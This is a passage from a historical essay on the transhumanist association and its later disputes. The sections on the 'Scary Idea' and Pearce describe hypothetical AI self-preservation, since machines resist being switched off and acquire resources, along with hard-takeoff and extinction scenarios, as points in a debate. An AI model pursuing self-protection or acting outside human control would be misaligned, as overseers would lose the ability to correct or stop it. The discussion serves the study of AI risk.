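Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter human nature, had a more basic objection than either side in this quarrel. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several thinkers to name the world's most dangerous ideas, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. Two years earlier, in *Our Posthuman Future*, he had argued that liberal democracy depends on something all humans share that gives them equal dignity and rights. He called it "Factor X" and left it undefined. If enhancement destroyed it, equal rights would lose their foundation, and he feared that violence and oppression would follow.

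The lawyers George Annas and Lori Andrews, with Rosario Isasi, expected posthumans to regard ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and thought ordinary people might attack first. They therefore proposed making inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity.

Bostrom replied that dignity does not depend on leaving human nature as it is. In an abstract that Hughes circulated before the conference (Hughes 2003, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*), Bostrom argued that technology has already made people's lives and abilities vastly different from those of their "technologically naked" ancestors without making them less human, so he saw room for a posthuman dignity as well. In his *History*, Bostrom agreed with Annas that murder and enslavement would be atrocities, but denied that they were a likely result of genetic changes to improve health, memory or lifespan.

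This is a good answer to the question of who deserves rights. Since Fukuyama did not define Factor X, he could not show that a better memory would remove it. The answer is less complete as a response to his fear of oppression. Posthumans might have as much dignity as humans and still treat humans badly, and the 2007 survey suggests that many of the association's members were unsure how things would turn out.

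Bostrom also conceded that if people became able to build a single entity that could destroy the human race, such as a superintelligent machine, going ahead without thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features could count as a crime against humanity. He was therefore willing to use Annas's severe language about superintelligence, though not about genetics.

### Carrico's charge of transcendence

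Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric, attacked transhumanism from the left, though he had earlier proofread half of Bostrom's 2003 FAQ and defended Hughes's democratic transhumanism against Bailey. He came to think the whole movement suffered from what he called "superlative" futurology. A new medical treatment raises practical questions about whether it works, what it costs and who can get it. In Carrico's view, futurists inflate these questions into promises of superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance, which resemble the traditional attributes of God and distract from the politics of actual technologies.

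IEET itself published one of Carrico's attacks, *What "Becomes" Post-Humanity?*, in which he objected to people who already identified with a superior species that did not yet exist. He put this down to social alienation, and thought it helped explain why anti-democratic politics was so common among people who used the word "posthuman" online. His tone later hardened. In *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009) he ridiculed Hughes for enlisting the long-dead Condorcet and Diderot. *The Funhouse Mirror Has Two Faces* (2013), another post on his blog, is about people who "think they are part of a techno-transcendental movement sweeping the world".

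Bostrom had partly answered this criticism before most of it appeared. His *History* maintains that transhumanism does not depend on whether superintelligence or uploading is feasible, because memory-improving drugs and the genetic screening of embryos already raise the same issues. He also wanted transhumanists to approach questions about humanity's long-term fate with evidence and without "wishful thinking or mysticism". Hughes conceded some of Carrico's point, calling the plan to protect humanity by building a friendly superintelligence a form of "magical thinking".

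Carrico's criticism works well against people who expected technology to deliver them from politics, but less well against warnings of extinction. Those warnings also resemble religion, since religions predict apocalypse as well as paradise, but the resemblance cannot show whether a particular machine or virus would be dangerous. That depends on technical evidence, which Carrico himself wanted people to attend to.

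### Where the risk research went

By this time three other institutes were doing most of the work on existential risk that had some connection with the association. Their ties to the association differed widely.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, did not grow out of the association. Reason (2007) described its chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human machine would be friendly to people. Its clearest link to the association is Yudkowsky's part in the 2003 FAQ. Its money came from outside the association, and Hughes names Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, as its principal backer. The speaker list for *The Singularity Summit 2007* includes Hughes, Thiel and Yudkowsky, but this shows only that the two groups overlapped, and Hughes was a critic of the institute's approach.

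IEET was much closer to the WTA. Bostrom and Hughes founded it, in 2004 according to Bostrom and in 2005 according to Hughes. In 2005 Bostrom chaired both organisations, and Hughes was executive director of both until he gave up one of the posts. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had published Bostrom's paper on existential risk, also moved to IEET, and by 2008 Pete Shanks, another critic, was describing it as IEET's. But IEET's stated purpose was to promote the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities, and catastrophic risk was only one of its interests.

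Oxford became the academic base for risk research after Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, within a school endowed by the technology writer James Martin. Bostrom directed the institute until it closed in 2024, and Sandberg joined him there. Bostrom also set up a programme on global catastrophic risks, which led to a book of that name in 2008. He continued to write about transhumanism, since the institute's list of publications includes Bostrom (2007), in *Transhumanist valuing*.

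The association thus supplied the Oxford institute with people and ideas, but probably not with money. It had unpaid directors, one employee and almost no funds, so it could not have paid for a research programme. Oxford could also offer the academic standing that the association had sought since 1998. These are plausible reasons for the move, though Bostrom does not give them in his *History*.

### Risk at the TransVision conferences

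The association's annual conferences were still mainly about enhancement. The theme of TransVision 2003, held at Yale, was "The Adaptable Human Body", and most of the talks that Hughes announced were on bioethics. Annas debated the biophysicist Gregory Stock on whether to accept the genetic path to posthumanity. Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned that the step from the first assembler to the first desktop factory might take only weeks, leaving little time to prepare. David Calverley, a lawyer, spoke about the legal status of artificial intelligence.

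Bailey (2004) reports in *The Transhumans Are Coming!* that about 125 people attended TransVision 2004 in Toronto. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey told them the chance of effectively reversing ageing within 25 years was 50/50. Mark Walker asked whether parents might select embryos for honesty and kindness, and Robin Hanson argued that perfectly rational posthumans would be unable to agree to disagree. Bailey mentions no talk about dangerous AI, though he could easily have left one out of a magazine column.

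The 2007 conference in Chicago had the theme "Transhumanity Saving Humanity" and featured the actor William Shatner as a speaker. The blog post *TransVision 2007* (2007) reports that the second day covered AI, global warming, sustainable housing and virtual reality. Reason's *Would you give up your immortality* (2007) recounts that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, playfully proposed solving overpopulation by uploading ten billion people to a computer of a few cubic metres. Existential risk came up in a talk by Philippe van Nedervelde, which a set of notes, *Transvision Thursday Afternoon Session 26* (2007), records as covering responsible nanotechnology and the Lifeboat Foundation's efforts to protect humanity.

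So the association was still concerned with extinction, but on this evidence its speakers talked more about nanotechnology than about AI when they discussed danger. People could discuss the dangers of AI at the Singularity Summit, which drew about 600 people to San Francisco that September.

### The new name

In July 2008 the association asked its members to vote on replacing "transhumanism" with "H+" or "humanity plus". In *Putting Makeup on a Pig*, Reynolds (2008) quotes the argument for the change, which was that most "thought leaders" did not call themselves transhumanists, that some would not join because of the word, and that graduate students might think it "detrimental to their careers". The members evidently agreed, because in *H+ ≈ Humanity+ ≈ Humanity Plus ≈ WTA ≈ Extropy (etc.)*, Shanks (2008) found the relaunch under way by October, with a new website still "coming soon". Hughes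 dates the change to 2009.

Reynolds thought the problem was the idea, not the name, since few people look forward to a future in which the enhanced rule everyone else. Shanks saw the latest "reboot" of a 1990s fantasy that had failed first as extropy and then as the WTA. His chronology is wrong, because the WTA and the Extropy Institute existed side by side for eight years.

Some evidence suggests that the name did put scholars off. Bioethicists such as John Harris and Julian Savulescu defended enhancement in these years, and Hughes remarks that some of them went further than transhumanists by arguing that people have a duty to enhance themselves. Yet they insisted that they were the moderates. Dislike of enhancement cannot explain why they did so, though it may well explain the wider public's reaction.

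The public may also not have known the word. In 2006 Hughes boasted that journalists now used "transhumanist" without explaining it. Two years later R. U. Sirius, the editor of the association's new magazine, told people he was working on a "transhumanist webzine" to see whether anybody knew what he meant. He reported that so far nobody did.

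## Humanity+ and the disputes over its legacy, 2008 to 2026

Humanity+ launched *h+ Magazine* in the autumn of 2008 with R. U. Sirius as editor. The magazine began as a quarterly and later continued as a website, and Peter Rothman was among its subsequent editors. In 2010 the association held conferences at Harvard and Caltech. Bostrom and Pearce had planned an academic anthology in the 1990s, but Max More and Natasha Vita-More eventually edited one, *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013).

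The rivalry with the extropians had ended, and they now had a large part in running the association. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel chaired it in 2010. Vita-More, once president of the Extropy Institute, later became chair and then executive director, while More headed the cryonics organisation Alcor from 2011 to 2020. According to Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path*, Vita-More was executive director until August 2024, and the board chose one of its members, Edward Hudgins, to succeed her. Some listings still named Vita-More in 2026, but the announcement is better evidence about the association's own staff. However, it dates the closure of the Extropy Institute to 2004, two years too early.

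Humanity+ remained small. The announcement credits Vita-More's leadership with raising just over $400,000 in donations and highlights a 2020 summit with 3,000 attendees. It counts advanced AI among the movement's successes and mentions no danger from it. Hudgins comes from public policy and founded a group to unite entrepreneurs, technologists and "advocates of liberty", so the leadership has probably moved away from Hughes's politics. In Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*, Hughes recalls that when the association started receiving money from Peter Thiel, people began talking about seasteading, which means building self-governing communities at sea.

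Other veterans worked elsewhere. David Wood runs London Futurists, a discussion group, and *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* (Hughes, 2021) names him as one of the few thinkers who still use the word "technoprogressive". George Dvorsky, a co-founder of the Toronto Transhumanist Association, explained the dangers of superintelligence to a wide readership on the websites io9 and Gizmodo. Giulio Prisco turned to religion and founded the Turing Church, based on the hope that future science will resurrect the dead.

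Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and novelist, founded the Transhumanist Party in 2014 and campaigned for the US presidency in a bus shaped like a coffin. The party was separate from Humanity+, which, as an American charity, may not back candidates. Luis Arroyo, vice-chairman of the party's New York branch, told Hughes that its leaders are libertarian but that more members now argue for left-wing positions.

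### The "Scary Idea"

The association's leaders disagreed about AI. While Goertzel was chair, Michael Vassar, who led the Singularity Institute, sat on the board. The Institute had helped fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, in 2008. Goertzel had also been the Institute's director of research for a time, though OpenCog was the only project he directed there. Then people influenced by the Institute began telling him that his work would kill everyone. One said that building AGI without being certain it was safe was comparable to committing the Holocaust.

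Goertzel (2010) replied to them in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He described the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for provably safe AGI, or something close to it, is "highly likely" to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity but denied that this was the likely result. Since he could find no clear argument for the idea in print, he reconstructed one from four premises.

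**Most possible minds would not be friendly to people.** Goertzel found this fairly plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He made a better objection in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director. He said that nobody proposes to build a random mind, and that developers would give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care and integrate it into society. This answers the premise as he stated it, but developers could try to give an AGI friendly goals and still fail.

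Goertzel also doubted that a highly intelligent machine would keep a "stupid" goal, such as reshaping every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by standards the machine does not share, and that the machine would probably not change it. Goertzel answered that real minds may not be driven wholly by explicit goals and so might drift away from such a goal, but he admitted he had no rigorous argument. Even if he is right, a machine could drift towards something equally bad for people.

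**Human values are complex and fragile, so a nearly correct copy of them could go badly wrong.** Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in a 2009 essay. If a machine had every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with endless repetitions of one ideal experience. Goertzel's historical evidence does not really answer this, because all those changes took place among people with similar brains.

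**Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself rapidly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.** Goertzel accepted that this "hard takeoff" was possible but could not estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. By 2012 he had written an article arguing that an intelligence explosion is probable, so the disagreement was largely about how much warning people would get. Gradual progress helps only if people can learn from the faults of early systems what more capable ones will do.

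Muehlhauser argued that a hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist. Goertzel was unsure how probable this was, and thought it depended on features of AGI that only experiments would reveal. Muehlhauser relied partly on the researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals. Goertzel thought this held only for a population of AIs competing with one another. A reader of the dialogue objected that these drives follow from having goals at all, which seems right, since a machine can do little to achieve its goals once someone switches it off.

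Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which may change, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He suspected that any powerful mind running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. These are good reasons to doubt the Institute's remedy, but they don't show that AGI without such a proof is safe.

His own plan was to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. People could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGI, and he compared avoiding beneficial AGI over speculative fears to "killing my grandma". The association's FAQ had made much the same argument about the harm of delay.

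Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Goertzel complained that the Institute's supporters, when challenged, retreated from claiming near-certain doom to claiming only a "non-zero risk". He was right that these are very different claims, but most of the possible probabilities lie between them. If the chance of extinction were 10%, the Scary Idea would be false, but there would still be a strong reason not to build AGI.

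Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the missing argument. Goertzel replied in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2015 that Bostrom had shown that disaster was possible, but not that it was likely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives developers little control over the goals the AI ends up with, a case that does not depend on random minds.

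That directly answers Goertzel's best objection. He replied the same year that an AGI's design and upbringing would still shape its values, and he continues to pursue AGI through SingularityNET, a decentralised AI network he founded. Training on human writing has given machines a detailed understanding of what people value without anyone having to define it, which supports his view that values need not be formalised. But his view also requires machines to act on those values, and a machine can understand them without doing so.

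In 2010 he was glad that only a small group of futurists believed the Scary Idea. By 2026 the podcast Technoprogressive Hub was describing the US senator Bernie Sanders as "channeling" some of Yudkowsky's concerns. Hughes, its host, worries about AI's risks and wants it regulated, but is uncomfortable with Sanders's opposition to data centres.

### Pearce on digital minds

David Pearce took a third position, that a digital computer cannot be a unified conscious subject, whatever program it runs. A person looking at a room experiences the whole scene at once, although separate groups of brain cells process its colours, shapes and movements. The question of how the brain combines these into one experience is called the binding problem. Pearce conjectures that the brain does this through quantum effects that ordinary computers cannot use. He expects full superintelligence to come from biologically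 enhanced humans, with digital machines as their tools.

The quantum conjecture is speculative, and many physicists doubt that the necessary effects could last long enough in a warm brain. If Pearce is right, uploading would be a disaster even if the copy behaved exactly like the original person, because the copy would have no unified experience. The conjecture would also mean that a digital AI could not suffer as a single subject, which matters to Pearce because he wants to abolish suffering.

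AI could be dangerous even if Pearce is right that digital computers cannot be conscious. A machine could protect itself or use up resources that people need without feeling anything. Pearce also argues that machines without unified experience cannot understand what suffering is, and so lack part of full intelligence. But a machine can cause suffering without understanding it. His argument would be reassuring only if the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as planning or designing weapons, required consciousness. That is hard to rely on, because digital computers already do so much intellectual work.

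### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined "TESCREAL" for seven ideologies that they believe drive the pursuit of AGI. These are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that superintelligence is coming and that people should help it go well), modern cosmism (which looks forward to humanity spreading through space and merging with technology), rationalism (the movement around Yudkowsky), effective altruism (the attempt to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). The acronym dates from a series on eugenics that Torres curated for Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

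Gebru and Torres set out the full argument in a 2024 paper. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises their evidence in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the seven ideologies share many adherents and are all closely tied to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. Gebru and Torres find the old discriminatory attitudes "pervasive" in today's communities, citing remarks by leading figures, an "obsession with IQ" and support for the writer Charles Murray. They add that sympathetic billionaires have given these communities tens of billions of dollars.

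Gebru and Torres conclude from this history that warnings about AI safety let companies present themselves as humanity's protectors while they release harmful products. The same people who warn that AGI may bring apocalypse also promise that it will bring utopia. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, describes the language of "safety" as a way to "evade accountability". *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not include Black and marginalised people.

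The association's history strongly supports the claim that these movements shared people. Yudkowsky worked on its FAQ, and its press published Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. But the two disagreed about whether anyone should build AGI, which is the most important practical question about it. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Torres, writing about a similar quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists, answers that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". That is a fair description of the future Goertzel and Yudkowsky both hoped for, but it would be a poor guide to what either wants governments to do now.

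Hughes and the neuroscience researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym in an essay whose title places it among "conspiracy theories". Both criticised it again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes has an obvious interest in the dispute, since the acronym groups his democratic socialism with Thiel's politics. His surveys of the association support his claim that its members hold a range of political views, but they did not measure racial attitudes, so they cannot refute the charge of discrimination. A selection of offensive quotations cannot show that discriminatory attitudes are pervasive, either.

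### Eugenics in the association's texts

Transhumanism has roots in eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. It is less clear what the association inherited from him.

In his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the crunches, the disasters in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. He suggested that if intellectually talented people kept having fewer children, humanity might become less intelligent but more fertile. He did not consider this a serious danger, because measured IQ had been rising, genetic engineering would soon let parents choose such traits, and evolution was so slow that other developments would make the issue "moot". He proposed no policy to stop anyone from having children, but he did treat differences in fertility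 between more and less "talented" people as a possible threat to civilisation, which was a central worry of the early eugenicists.

The 2003 FAQ condemns the forced sterilisations of early twentieth-century eugenics, along with the racial and class assumptions behind them, and defends people's freedom to decide whether and how to reproduce. It says parents should be free to use genetic screening and enhancement, and arguably have a moral duty to use safe methods that would make their children healthier. It leaves that duty to parents' consciences but would let the state forbid modifications that clearly harm a child.

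Coercion was the worst feature of historical eugenics, so the difference is large. But it does not settle the whole dispute, because private choices can also express contempt for disabled people, and social pressure can make a legally optional test hard to refuse. Gebru and Torres can reasonably call the FAQ's position a form of eugenics in the broad sense that some bioethicists use, but they would need a further argument to show that it shares the older movement's racism.

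### The 1996 email

The most damaging evidence of racism is an email that Bostrom himself sent to the extropians' list in 1996, when he was a student. He wrote that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur, according to The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email*. He made the email public in January 2023 after hearing that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material.

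In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting, wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now", and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive capacity, but left it to experts to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He so disowned the email without saying that its factual claim was false. He denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand it, but favoured giving parents wide choice, including over some genetic enhancements.

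Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* linked Bostrom's email to the criticism of his remarks on dysgenic pressures. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. He published only an extract from the decision, so its reasoning is unclear.

The email predates the association by more than a year, and he sent it to an unmoderated mailing list. Even so, it makes the dysgenics passage harder to read as a passing entry in a long list, since he wrote both and both concern inherited intelligence. The email is much weaker evidence about his colleagues, and it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

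### Whether origins count against an argument

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some AI ethicists hold that these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend. Applied generally, this reasoning would also discredit the statistical idea of correlation, which Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, introduced and which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. People with other ideologies can also come to fear AI. Hughes points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns about AI, calls himself a socialist.

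Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, and that developers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead. This is a serious engineering objection, and it does not depend on transhumanism's historical links to eugenics. It also puts them closer to Yudkowsky than to Goertzel on whether to build AGI.

An argument's origins matter more when it relies on its author's judgement, as Bostrom's 25% figure did. His background and biases are relevant to how far readers should trust that figure. Origins also matter when a definition depends on values. Bostrom counted the permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster, which makes sense only to someone who thinks becoming posthuman is extremely valuable. A reader who rejects that ideal can dismiss many of his crunches, but still has to consider the risk of a machine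 killing everyone.
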